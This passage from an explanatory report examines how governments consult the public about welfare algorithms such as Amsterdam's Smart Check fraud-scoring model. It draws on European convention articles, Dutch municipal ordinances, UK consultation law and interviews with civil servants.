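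The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 19, each party is to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation "as appropriate". A government could probably satisfy this with a national debate about AI, without ever asking job-seekers about the system that scores them. Article 16 is more relevant, since those who assess a system's risks should consider the views of people whose rights it may affect, though again only where appropriate.

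The Dutch Participation Act goes further by requiring every municipality to have rules for involving benefit recipients, though the details vary. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), which governed the council during Smart Check, required the city's executive to "explicitly weigh" the council's advice. The council normally had four weeks to respond to a request, and the city could ignore late advice, but the city had no duty to reply. The ordinance also forbade the city to disadvantage members because of their role, which addresses the fear that claimants might lose their benefits for voicing criticism. In Wormerland, a small municipality north of Amsterdam, Gemeente Wormerland's *Verordening Adviesraad Sociaal Domein* (2025) requires the executive to answer in writing within six weeks and to give reasons if it departs from the advice.

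British authorities have no general duty to consult people about welfare software. If they do consult, the courts expect them to ask while their plans are still being formed, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously consider the answers. These rules go back to a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. Amsterdam would have done fairly well on timing. Its officials went to the Participation Council about a year and a half before the pilot, although they had begun designing the system two years earlier.

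### Why public bodies seldom ask

Officials may have reasons to avoid consulting the public even where the law encourages it. *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), by the British campaign group Connected by Data, is based on interviews with eight civil servants and participation specialists with experience of central government. The study concerns justice and education, so it is only indirect evidence about welfare. Interviewees first responded to a hypothetical situation, in a version of "story completion", so they could be franker than if they had begun with their own department.

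Most of the eight interviewees described a culture of risk aversion, in which colleagues feared what might happen if they opened their work to the public and the media. The other main obstacles were money and time, and the amount a department set aside reflected how much its leaders valued public engagement. Interviewees thought that support from senior staff would help, and that the push to adopt AI was a chance to make engagement more normal in the civil service. Because the sample was small and everyone in it had taken part in public engagement projects, it cannot show how common these attitudes are. Officials who oppose engagement might give other reasons, such as doubts about its usefulness.

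Officials' fear of scrutiny is understandable. Amsterdam gave the journalists its documents and code almost immediately, and they published a detailed account of how its model had failed. But keeping quiet may not protect officials elsewhere. Lighthouse Reports also investigated Rotterdam, which told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups.

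Making officials fill in a form about participation does not seem to be enough to get them to involve residents. *Rekenkamer kritisch* (Wagemakers and Hielkema, 2022) reports on an audit of Amsterdam's requirement that officials describe how they have involved residents in their plans. Two years after the city introduced it, officials rarely explained why they had not involved residents, and strikingly often they invited organisations instead of residents. The city has since adopted a general participation ordinance that encourages officials to state explicitly how much influence people will have (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

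Timing is also a problem for agencies that buy their software, because the supplier may have made the main choices before the agency could ask anyone. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* mentions new principles for involving the public when governments purchase AI. An agency that consulted job-seekers before signing a contract could still ask for a model without a deduction for mothers, or decide not to buy a model at all.

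### Does consultation mainly lend legitimacy?

Critics of consultation argue that it mostly makes decisions look democratic after officials have taken them. Amsterdam offers some good evidence for this. One of the two purposes the 2015 ordinance listed for the Participation Council was to increase support for the way the city carried out welfare law. The summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm" but omits that the council's main input on use was that the city should stop. The Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, which officials last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer and more effective than caseworkers, and mentions neither the council's objections nor the pilot's results.

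Suppliers can also use a favourable result in their marketing. Beam, which sells software that transcribes caseworkers' conversations, worked with Nesta on a public deliberation about its product. Connected by Data's *Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice* (2026) reports that 74% of people agreed the benefits outweighed the risks. But the deliberation also identified inaccuracies and overreliance as the most worrying risks, which buyers can check for.

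Consultation has also led to changes. Amsterdam dropped applicants' age from its model, and Britain's standard for publishing information about algorithms has two tiers partly because members of the public asked for them. *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), by Joan Font and colleagues, examined what happened to 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Authorities were more likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, did not challenge existing policy and had support within the municipality. None of the proposals was about software like Smart Check, but the pattern fits, because removing a variable required little of the Amsterdam team, while stopping would have ended its project.

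This kind of influence can matter a good deal to the people concerned, even if it may look trivial to someone who opposes the whole system. Removing the deduction for care obligations, for example, would have mattered to some Austrian mothers. A fair test of whether a consultation was a token one is whether a different answer could have changed the decision. Amsterdam's consultation passes this test on the choice of data but fails it on whether to use the model at all, because the pilot went ahead despite the council's strongly negative answer.

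A duty to reply like Wormerland's would have required Amsterdam to explain in writing, in spring 2022, why finding the 3% of applications that were fraudulent justified scoring every applicant. It would not have given the advisory council a veto. If Amsterdam had also sent both letters to the elected city council, councillors could have debated the question a year before the pilot instead of hearing about the project when it was about to begin.
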